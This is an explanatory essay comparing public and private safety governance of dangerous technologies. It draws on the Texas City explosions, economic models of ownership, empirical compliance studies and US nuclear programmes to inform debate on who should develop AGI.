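# Government and private-sector safety governance of high-risk dual-use technologies, and what it implies for AGI

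## What it means for a state or a company to govern a dangerous technology

Safety governance is the set of rules, checks and incentives that determine how an organisation handles the risk of serious harm. It matters most for technologies that can kill many people or alter human bodies, such as nuclear reactors, pathogen laboratories, aircraft and performance-enhancing drugs. States have run some of these and companies others, and both have neglected safety precautions and hidden failures. People now disagree about whether companies or states should lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some would leave it to competing companies, with more or less supervision, and others would put it in a single project directed by a government.

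Texas City, a port near Houston, has had one disaster of each kind. On the morning of 16 April 1947, according to Justice Robert Jackson of the U.S. Supreme Court, smoke rose from a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser aboard the steamship Grandcamp. Within the hour, 880 tons of it exploded. The fire spread to a second ship, the High Flyer, which blew up early the next morning. More than 560 people died and about 3,000 were injured. The federal government owned the plants that made the fertiliser, and federal officials had set its specifications. They had also stopped tests of its explosion risk before they were finished, against the laboratory's recommendation. According to HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025), the sacks carried the fertiliser's name but nothing about the danger. Victims brought about 300 claims, worth $200 million. The government defeated them in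 a test case, *Dalehite et al. v. United States* (1953), which the Supreme Court decided by four votes to three, according to ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947*.

In March 2005 workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid shot from a vent, an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour, and 15 people died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, blamed failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation". Soon after BP acquired the site in 1999, its chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. Internal audits had warned of serious problems since 2002, and a safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk. PBS's *Oil and Gas Giant BP to Pay Fines Totaling $373M* (2007) reported that BP agreed to plead guilty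 to a felony. By then it had spent $1.6 billion compensating victims, according to International Business Times' *BP to pay $373 million in fines in U.S. cases*.

The comparison is imperfect because almost sixty years separate the two accidents, the law of negligence changed a great deal in between, and BP was far richer than most companies that handle explosives. But in both cases people inside the organisation had reason to worry, and production went ahead. The cases differed more in what outsiders could do about it afterwards.

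### Dual use, enhancement and safety culture

The Texas City fertiliser was a dual-use technology. Its main ingredient had long been used in explosives, the manufacturing process came from an explosives patent, and the plants were former ordnance works. European export law, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, applies the term to items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. The control list runs from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and aircraft navigation. A wider sense, common in writing on biology and AI, covers any technology with both civilian benefits and the potential for serious harm, including military use. The wider sense is more useful for safety because a technology can cause serious harm without anyone intending it as a weapon, as the Grandcamp's cargo did.

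Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise human performance beyond normal health. *Enhancement, Biomedical* (Douglas, 2013) gives cosmetic surgery and doping in sport as the best-established examples. Enhancement is awkward to regulate because the same procedure can be treatment or enhancement, depending on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* gives the example of surgery to strengthen an ankle, which is a medical treatment but may raise concerns when a cyclist wants it for a competitive edge. It concludes that attempts to single out "enhancement technologies" for special oversight will fail, because no technology is inherently an enhancement technology.

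Safety culture means the habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation report hazards and act on them. The term dates from 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their review of the Chernobyl reactor accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it more fully, requiring that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants "as an overriding priority", ahead of production and project schedules if necessary. The advisers expected every organisation to reply that it already did this, so they added questions about tangible evidence.

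BP's refinery shows why it matters what evidence a company uses to judge safety. Managers worked on slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and executives relied on injury statistics, while the equipment containing flammable liquids kept deteriorating. Supervisors signed off equipment checks that nobody had done. A 2004 workforce survey found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", so the people nearest the hazard had a better idea of it than the injury statistics gave.

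### Who runs it and who can stop it

The phrase "public or private" conflates who operates a technology with who can halt it. The operator is the agency, contractor or company that runs the hazardous activity. An overseer is a separate body that can inspect the operator and make it stop. A state or a company can fill either role, and an operator may have no overseer.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Who can stop it | Example |
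|---|---|---|---|
| State operator checking itself | A government agency | The agency's own chiefs | The US Navy's reactor programme |
| State operator with an outside overseer | An agency or state-owned company | A separate agency | The Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Contractor-operated site | A company under contract, in a government-owned facility | The agency that owns the site | The Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in Colorado |
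| Company under a regulator | A company | A government agency | Boeing, under the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Company under a self-regulatory organisation | A company | An industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency | US reactor owners, under the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
| Company with no overseer | A company | Its own managers and board | Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in the early 2020s |

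Real cases don't fit neatly into the rows. The Army owned the 1947 fertiliser plants, but firms including du Pont and the Hercules Powder Company ran plants in the programme for their costs plus a fixed fee, while Army officers supervised them. This split left gaps in responsibility. The officer commanding one plant asked headquarters to set a maximum loading temperature because heat was ruining the bags. Headquarters replied that temperature was a matter of process control and did not belong in the specifications, and left them unchanged.

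Having a regulator also does not guarantee effective oversight. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had required BP to study the tower's pressure-relief system, and by 2005 the study was 13 years overdue. Investigators quoted in The Vindicator's *OSHA at fault in fatal blast at BP refinery, report says* thought OSHA had too few qualified inspectors. According to the findings reported in Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*, OSHA also sent its inspectors mainly to sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rare catastrophes.

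The Chemical Safety Board can investigate and recommend but cannot shut anything down. It also may not last. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* that the US president had tried to abolish it.

### What outsiders can do to each kind of operator

Licensing lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an international treaty, each country's regulator has legal authority to grant licences and to regulate a reactor from site selection to decommissioning. The threat of losing a licence is serious for a company because it would also lose its income. When a public agency operates the reactor, it and the regulator work for the same government, so the treaty calls for an effective separation between regulators and the bodies that promote nuclear energy.

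James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977) that getting one agency to change another's behaviour might be a bigger problem than red tape. In the United States, these disputes often stay inside the executive branch. An executive order sends legal disputes between agencies, including those over which agency may regulate an activity, to the Attorney General. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the General Counsel, Department of Energy* (1987) applied that order to a dispute between the Department of Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. Welton (2025) says the Authority has "a muddled theory of accountability" and discusses its troubles, including a coal ash disaster. The nuclear regulator had power over the Authority's reactors but not its coal ash.

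Fines make carelessness more expensive. The federal government recovered about $137 million from BP over safety violations at Texas City, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Largest Single-facility Clean Air Act Penalty*, and BP carried out about $1.4 billion of corrective work. Ohio, by contrast, spent six years trying to make the Department of Energy clean up Fernald, a federal uranium plant in the state, as May (1993) recounts in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio*. Ohio sought $250,000 in penalties, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The department invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue or penalise a government without its consent.

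In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the department accepted that it could face "coercive" fines, which push an agency to obey a court order, but claimed immunity from fines for past violations. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. Later that year, Congress amended the hazardous-waste law to allow fines for past violations, which shows that a legislature can lift immunity but that somebody has to persuade it first. Even then, taxpayers pay the fines, and the official who made the decision may not be personally affected.

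Liability, the duty to pay the people one has harmed, meets the same obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence where a private person would be liable. It excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". In *Dalehite* the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered the fertiliser programme, including the specifications for bagging and labelling, because officials had made those decisions at a planning level. The exclusion also covered subordinates who followed the plan. Oddly, the government may therefore escape liability for a careless plan approved at a high level, even though it can be liable for a careless truck driver.

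Without the exclusion, anyone who lost out from a policy could ask a judge to reconsider it by calling it negligent. Jackson accepted this reason for the exclusion in his dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, writing that "it is not a tort for government to govern", but he objected to where the majority drew the line. He argued that a government that manufactures and ships goods does what private firms do, and that the Court "certainly would hold a private corporation liable in this situation". On the majority's reading, he wrote, the old maxim that the king can do no wrong had merely become "The King can do only little wrongs". Jackson's argument seems stronger than the majority's, at least for bagging temperatures, and the Court has since narrowed the exclusion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it ruled that officials who break a specific mandatory rule are not exercising discretion.

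Liability weakens against companies because they can run out of money, whereas a state has the money but may refuse to pay. Bankruptcy limits what victims can collect, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. A company with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident creates an expected harm of $1 billion. But it can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Statutes that cap liability have a similar effect.

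Insurers can sometimes push a company to operate more safely by inspecting its plant, charging more for bad practice or refusing cover. The US government mostly bears its own risks rather than buying insurance, so it faces less of this pressure.

Elections and legislative inquiries are the main substitutes where a state cannot be sued. Voters can remove a government, but an election turns on many issues at once, and voters can only weigh hazards they know about. Legislators control agency budgets, can summon officials and can vote compensation, which took eight years after the 1947 Texas City explosion. In the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 378* (1955), legislators accepted "compassionate responsibility" and capped awards at $25,000 a claim. They had the Secretary of the Army, whose department had run the programme, settle the claims by deciding only causation, amounts and recipients, not fault.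 US Deadly Events' *1947 — April 16-17, Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX* puts the total at $17 million for 1,394 people. One claim remained after this scheme, and 27 years after the explosion the U.S. Congress' *For the relief of Mrs. Rita Petermann Brown* (1974) awarded $12,500 for a man's injuries.

Courts, whistleblowers and the press can act as checks on both state and private operators, and a lawsuit can expose facts even when the plaintiffs win no damages. The victims lost *Dalehite*, but the litigation produced a record of more than 30,000 pages. The effectiveness of all three checks depends on what the operator may lawfully keep secret.

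### Classified information and trade secrets

Classified information is information that a government restricts because its release could damage national security. Readers need a security clearance and a reason to know, and an American official who passes it to a reporter risks prison. Judges, some members of Congress and cleared inspectors can see it, but judges tend to defer to the executive about what can be revealed in open court. This is a problem for safety because the government that runs a dangerous program also decides what to keep secret about it. US rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but an outsider who cannot read a document can hardly tell whether they have done so.

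A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company chooses who sees it, but a regulator with the right powers can demand it, and a judge can order the company to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit, usually on condition that the opponent keeps it confidential. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which a person promises to keep information secret. It can cover information that would not interest competitors, such as a failed inspection. Someone who breaks one normally faces a civil suit rather than prison. US law protects employees who confidentially disclose trade secrets to officials when reporting a suspected violation of the law.

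State and company secrets also become public in different ways. Classified records become public through leaks, legislative inquiries, freedom-of-information requests or declassification, which in the United States usually happens after 25 years. Company secrets become public through lawsuits, investigators and departing staff, often sooner. Two years after the BP explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had interviewed 370 witnesses, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and published over 20 key documents, including internal audits and emails. BP had cooperated voluntarily, which not every company would do. A contractor doing classified work can be protected by both kinds of secrecy.

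The trial judge in *Dalehite* found that the government had not told the railways and ships carrying its fertiliser that the cargo could explode.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions can be asked of a weapons plant, a laboratory or an AI company:

1. **Who ran it?** The owner, the body that wrote the specifications and the employer of the staff may be three different organisations.
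2. **Who could stop it?** This includes people who had the power and left it unused. The *Dalehite* trial judge faulted the Coast Guard for not policing how the ships stored and loaded the fertiliser.
3. **What was secret from whom?** BP executives in London had seen the audits of the refinery. Its workers, according to the US Attorney quoted by PBS, had not heard about a dangerous start-up process at the plant.
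4. **How did the harm come to light?** An explosion announces itself, but contaminated groundwater or a falsified test may stay hidden for decades. An operator with few known accidents may therefore be safe, or may be good at concealment.
5. **What changed?** Promises and penalties are weak evidence of repair. BP agreed in 2005 to correct the deficiencies at Texas City and took a then-record $21 million penalty. When OSHA returned in 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, it found improvements, but also enough unfinished work to issue 270 notices for failure to fix known hazards, and it cited BP for 439 new wilful violations.

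## What economic theory predicts and what comparisons of public and private operators found

The five questions sort the facts of a case, but they don't predict whether a public or a private operator will be safer. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) provides an economic model that does, built around prisons. The model starts from the problem that nobody can write down in advance everything a careful operator should do, which is true of every hazardous site.

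### A model of cost-cutting

A government and a manager agree on a price and a basic standard for a service. Their contract is incomplete, meaning it leaves many situations uncovered, so the manager can put effort into two kinds of change. Effort e cuts running costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when a prison hires fewer guards. Effort i improves quality, adding a benefit of β(i) net of any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one dollar. Neither change breaks the contract, and the government can't write the right amounts of effort into it because no court could verify how much effort the manager made.

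Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keep all the savings, while the government bears the loss of quality. But to earn anything from an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government considers the harm before it agrees to a saving, so the manager has to consider it too. But the government could replace the manager and keep part of the idea. The manager therefore bargains over only a fraction λ (between 0 and 1) of the gain and gets half of that, or λ/2 of the gain.

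Each manager adds effort until one more dollar of it brings in only one more dollar. If c′(e) stands for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′(e) and β′(i) for the extra harm and extra improvement, the conditions are:

| | Effort on savings | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

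The private owner's condition omits the harm term, b′(e), so the owner cuts costs too far. The public manager takes the harm into account but gets so little of the gain that he puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The private owner also does too little to improve quality, though the public manager does even less unless λ is 1. Hart and colleagues conclude that private operation is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

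Suppose, for example, that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½, with all amounts in millions of dollars, and that every dollar saved does θ dollars of harm, so that b(e) = θc(e). The private owner chooses e = 4 and i = 1 regardless of θ. This saves 8, does 8θ of harm, adds 4 in quality and costs 5 in effort, so the social surplus is 7 − 8θ. The public manager chooses e = (1 − θ)²/4 and i = ¼, for a surplus of 1.75(1 + (1 − θ)²). Private ownership therefore produces the larger surplus only when θ is below about 0.63.

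| Harm per dollar saved (θ) | Best possible surplus | Private surplus | Public surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.3 | 5.96 | 4.60 | 2.61 |
| 0.6 | 4.64 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| 0.8 | 4.16 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 1.75 |

When θ is 0.8, public operation comes out ahead mainly because its manager hardly tries to cut costs. The private owner saves 8 but does 6.4 of harm, and the net gain of 1.6 is less than the 4 spent on effort. The public manager saves only 0.4 and makes only half as many improvements as the private owner. Job security also affects the result. If the government can't do without the manager (λ = 1), public operation is better once θ exceeds one third.

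### What θ means for safety

For a hazardous technology, θ is the damage to safety from each dollar saved in ways that no rule or contract forbids. It is low when an inspector can test what matters, such as the strength of a casing. It is high when safety depends on maintenance, training and a willingness to halt production, because an operator can neglect these for years before an outsider can prove it. BP's cuts at Texas City were probably of this kind.

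A good overseer can lower θ by writing more of these things into rules and checking them. Hart and colleagues note that a regulation works like an incomplete contract, so the same analysis applies to a company under a regulator. A private operator might therefore be the better choice under a strong overseer but the worse choice for the same technology under a weak one.

In their own examples, they favour private companies for producing weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters a great deal. They favour public control of the nuclear stockpile, because a private owner could threaten to withhold the weapons in an emergency, or to use them, unless the government paid more. A general could try this too, but the government could dismiss him at once if it suspected him. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract,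 and by then it might be too late to act.

For prisons they lean towards public operation, especially at maximum security, because contracts say little about when guards may use force. The contractor ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly because its bid assumed lower wages. It hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken terms of the contract, such as those on training, and the immigration service had not done what it could to enforce them. So even a contract's written terms protect people only if the government checks that the contractor follows them.

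Several assumptions make the model a poor guide to the most dangerous technologies. It assumes that the government can see how much harm a cost cut does, even though it couldn't prove this in court. A public manager who can hide the harm has much less reason to avoid such cuts. The basic version also assumes that officials act for society as a whole. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, they find that corruption leads to too much privatisation, since a politician can extract larger bribes by selling a facility, while patronage leads to too little.

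They also assume that harm never exceeds savings, so θ is at most 1. But skipping a $1 million repair can cause a disaster that costs thousands of times as much. If θ were 3 in the example above, private surplus would be −17, while public surplus would stay at 1.75 because the government would refuse every saving. To do that, the government would have to know the true value of θ, and the main difficulty with rare disasters is that nobody knows it.

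The model also leaves out races, since it has only one facility and no rival. A government that fears a rival will finish a weapon first may want its own managers to neglect safety, and then requiring official permission protects nobody. Competition can help in ordinary markets, where customers who can judge quality leave careless suppliers, but the people downwind of a chemical plant usually aren't its customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

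### Firms that cannot pay and agencies that will not comply

Hart and colleagues leave out limits on firms' wealth, which make private operation look worse. In the 1980s the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed why firms have weak incentives to prevent disasters they couldn't pay for, which he called the judgment-proof problem. Their incentives are even weaker for precautions that make a disaster smaller but no less likely. A company with $1 billion gains nothing from a measure that would shrink a $100 billion accident to $10 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

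Insurance improves safety if its price depends on the risk. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell studied the US law that makes reactor owners contribute to a shared fund for accidents. If all owners pay the same amount, careful owners subsidise careless ones. Dubin and Rothwell found that charging each owner according to the riskiness of its reactors would make reactors safer than equal payments would.

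A public agency has a different way of avoiding the cost. In a 1977 essay on whether a government can regulate itself, Wilson and Rachal argued that an agency that dislikes a rule can turn to its allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, and often win an exemption easily. "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," they wrote (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro, *When Governments Regulate Governments*, 2016). They concluded that people who want more regulation may have to favour leaving day-to-day management in private hands.

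The Tennessee Valley Authority is the standard example. It resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, and then won an exemption through legislation. Konisky and Teodoro also point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not credibly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

In theory, companies are careless about enormous losses because their wealth is limited, while political protection makes agencies careless about rules. Only evidence can show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a routine pollution limit and a reactor meltdown.

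### Violations at public and private facilities

Konisky and Teodoro drew two testable predictions from Wilson and Rachal's argument: public agencies will break rules more often than similar firms, and regulators will punish the agencies less. To pay for compliance, an agency has to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes, while a firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Regulators may depend on the agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants, and a legislature might overturn the penalty.

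To test this, they chose facilities that do much the same work whether publicly or privately owned. For the Clean Air Act, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89% of them public. They controlled statistically for size, past violations, local income and other conditions.

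| Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking any clean-air rule in a year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% relative to the average) |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | About 1 percentage point more likely (20% relative to the average) |
| Health violations per water utility | 0.02 more a year (14% relative to the average) |
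| Monitoring violations per water utility | 0.18 more a year (29% relative to the average) |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

About 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a relative gap of 20% means one extra facility in every hundred. The gap is clearest for monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of how ownership affects management than health violations, which can result from river pollution that managers don't control.

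The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations, because only the difference in fines was statistically significant. When the researchers widened the clean-air analysis to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. The researchers suggest that this sample mixed facilities too different to compare.

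Konisky and Teodoro called their work an "initial analysis" and asked for case studies of how regulators make these decisions. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky claimed only "pretty good evidence for power plants, hospitals and water utilities". Public bodies may take on jobs that firms turn down, such as supplying water to a poor town with old pipes, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro disagree with that conclusion and say the study's detailed results broadly match their own.

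The study gives moderate support to Wilson and Rachal. Public ownership seems to make ordinary compliance somewhat worse, at least where an outside regulator applies the same law to public and private owners. Many of the most dangerous state programmes had no such regulator, and the study can't show how they would compare with private operators.

### Reactors before and after a change of owner

Comparing a facility before and after it changes hands is a better test than comparing two different facilities, because much else about it stays the same. Under US electricity reforms in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change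 in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends and any fixed differences between the two groups.

Hausman found that safety improved at the sold reactors, although critics of the sales had expected profit-seeking owners to cut corners. The sold reactors had fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. They also had fewer fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. The sold plants also generated considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to strain them.

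Hausman (2014) proposed an explanation in an article for the London School of Economics. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever the reactor shuts down. Better maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less reason to avoid shutdowns. In the prison model's terms, θ was low for these everyday failures because the harm fell largely on the owner.

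The result doesn't show that private operation is safer than public operation, since most of the utilities that sold reactors were private companies. Hausman also stressed that the mechanism depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that owners' limited liability leaves them with too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe. An owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect.

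*Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, a 2019 reanalysis in Energy Economics, weakened this finding. After correcting what it describes as errors in the earlier data and methods, it reports a much smaller effect of the sales on initiating events, and no significant effect when 2008 and 2009 are left out. A result that depends on two years shouldn't be given much weight. The predicted decline in safety still didn't appear, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that market owners run reactors better.

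There is some evidence that scrutiny matters whoever the owner is. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors that went through longer reviews for an operating licence later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This is a correlation, and a long review might reflect a cautious builder or a newer design as well as a demanding regulator. But regulators probably spend longest on the plants that worry them most, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern.

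### An industry that set its own rules

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without a demanding regulator. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

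King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes codes that listed more than 100 management practices but required no particular results. A member promised to reduce waste, for instance, but decided how much. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had expelled no company for falling short.

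King and Lenox measured the toxic emissions of 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could show real progress that had little to do with membership.

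The slower improvement is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared only with itself over time. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the study, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. The safest conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger returned to the question with better methods in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They argued that companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to adjust for size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80, depending on who filled in the form.

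They looked for pressures that would make a company join without directly affecting the plant under study. If New Jersey pressed Dow to clean up a plant there, for example, Dow might find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member as well. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution would then more plausibly be due to the programme. This works only if Dow doesn't also learn from the New Jersey clean-up how to reduce pollution in Louisiana, which is a questionable assumption for two plants with the same owner.

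Using this approach, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their sample covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their working paper, which used a slightly different sample, had found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither paper supports the industry's claim that the programme reduces pollution.

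Accidents, by contrast, fell. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even that would be a real benefit. Companies may have put their effort into the part of the codes that also saved them money, since accidents interrupt production and injure their own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

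From 2005, the association required members to get certified by a third party. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were. A certifier has much less power than an overseer because the company pays it and it can't shut a plant. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could report a bad operator to a federal regulator with the power to close its reactors.

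The programme may have done more to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This helps careful companies that would otherwise suffer for a careless one's mistakes, but it also reduces the pressure on the whole industry, whether or not its members have become safer.

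### Why everyday records reveal little about catastrophes

None of these studies measured the risk of catastrophe, because there were too few catastrophes to count. Suppose one group of 50 reactors had a yearly risk of a major accident of 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and another group of 50 had a risk of 1 in 1,000. The safer group would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a major accident, and the more dangerous group would still have a 61% chance. Most likely, neither group would have one, even though one group was ten times as dangerous as the other. After those 500 reactor-years without a major accident, a statistician using the usual 95% standard still couldn't rule out a yearly risk of about 6 in 1,000 per reactor.

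Researchers therefore count smaller failures and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of large ones. They sometimes do, because poor maintenance can cause both. But BP's managers watched injury statistics while the refinery's equipment decayed, and Responsible Care seems to have had opposite effects on accidents and pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study of Responsible Care, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. These accidents are serious but far smaller than the Bhopal disaster.

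Profit may also make a company good at avoiding small failures while doing much less to prevent the largest one. An unplanned shutdown immediately costs a reactor's owner money, so the owner has a strong incentive to prevent it. A meltdown, however, could cost the public far more than the owner could pay. A public agency could similarly neglect the largest risks if its leaders expect to leave before a disaster happens.

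Small gaps in compliance can't show which operator is safer overall. Suppose a public plant commits 20% more minor violations, costing an extra $1 million a year, while a private plant's yearly chance of a $100 billion accident is higher by 1 in 10,000. The extra accident risk costs an average of $10 million a year, ten times as much as the extra violations, but no study of this size could detect that difference in risk.

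### How unequal disclosure distorts the comparison

A record contains only the failures that someone noticed and wrote down. If a company and an agency each have 100 violations a year, and inspectors learn of 80 at the company but only 40 at the agency, the company will appear to have twice as many. The 14% gap in recorded health violations between public and private water utilities would reflect no real difference if violations at the public ones were 14% more likely to be recorded.

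A federal audit in 2011 found that states report too few drinking-water violations to the EPA, though it found no systematic bias in which ones they missed. Konisky and Teodoro argued that any bias would probably favour public utilities, in which case the true gap would be wider than the one they measured. This is plausible, because regulators who are reluctant to punish an agency may also be reluctant to record its violations, but nobody has seen the missing records to confirm it.

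King and Lenox faced the opposite possibility, that members of Responsible Care reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were. A 1995 Tennessee evaluation of prisons had the same problem. Over fifteen months, a privately run prison reported 214 injuries to inmates and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The evaluators played down the difference because the prisons might have counted injuries differently, but Hart and colleagues still thought the figures suggestive. Both views are reasonable, since even a difference this large proves little when nobody has checked how the injuries were counted.

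An operator that encourages staff to report hazards will at first have a worse record than one that punishes them for it, because more of its hazards are recorded. Penalties based on reported incidents add to the problem by discouraging reports. A sudden rise in reported problems after a new manager or inspector arrives may therefore reflect better reporting rather than worse safety.

Classified government failures often take longer to emerge than company failures. People living near US nuclear weapons plants, for example, learned about much of the pollution only decades later. But declassified files can eventually show in great detail what went wrong, and by then a company may have lawfully destroyed many of its records. Comparisons of recent cases may therefore miss more government failures than company failures, while comparisons of older cases may do the reverse.

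Evidence that the operator didn't produce, such as outsiders' measurements of contamination, is therefore more reliable. The time between a failure and its discovery is also informative, because it depends on how well an operator could conceal problems and not only on how often it had them.

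## US nuclear weapons plants and naval reactors

From the 1940s the US government made plutonium for bombs and built reactors for submarines, both in secret and with some of the same companies. The weapons plants became the country's worst hazardous waste problem, according to *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001). The naval programme has never reported a reactor accident. Both programmes were publicly owned and secret, so neither feature can explain this difference.

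### An agency with two duties

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the wartime bomb programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. It had to produce weapons material as fast as presidents wanted it while protecting workers and neighbours from the hazards of production. No outside body could inspect the plants, so the same commissioners settled any conflict between the two duties. Congress gave civilian reactors a separate regulator in the mid-1970s. The weapons plants went to the agency that became the Department of Energy in 1977, which continued to oversee its own safety.

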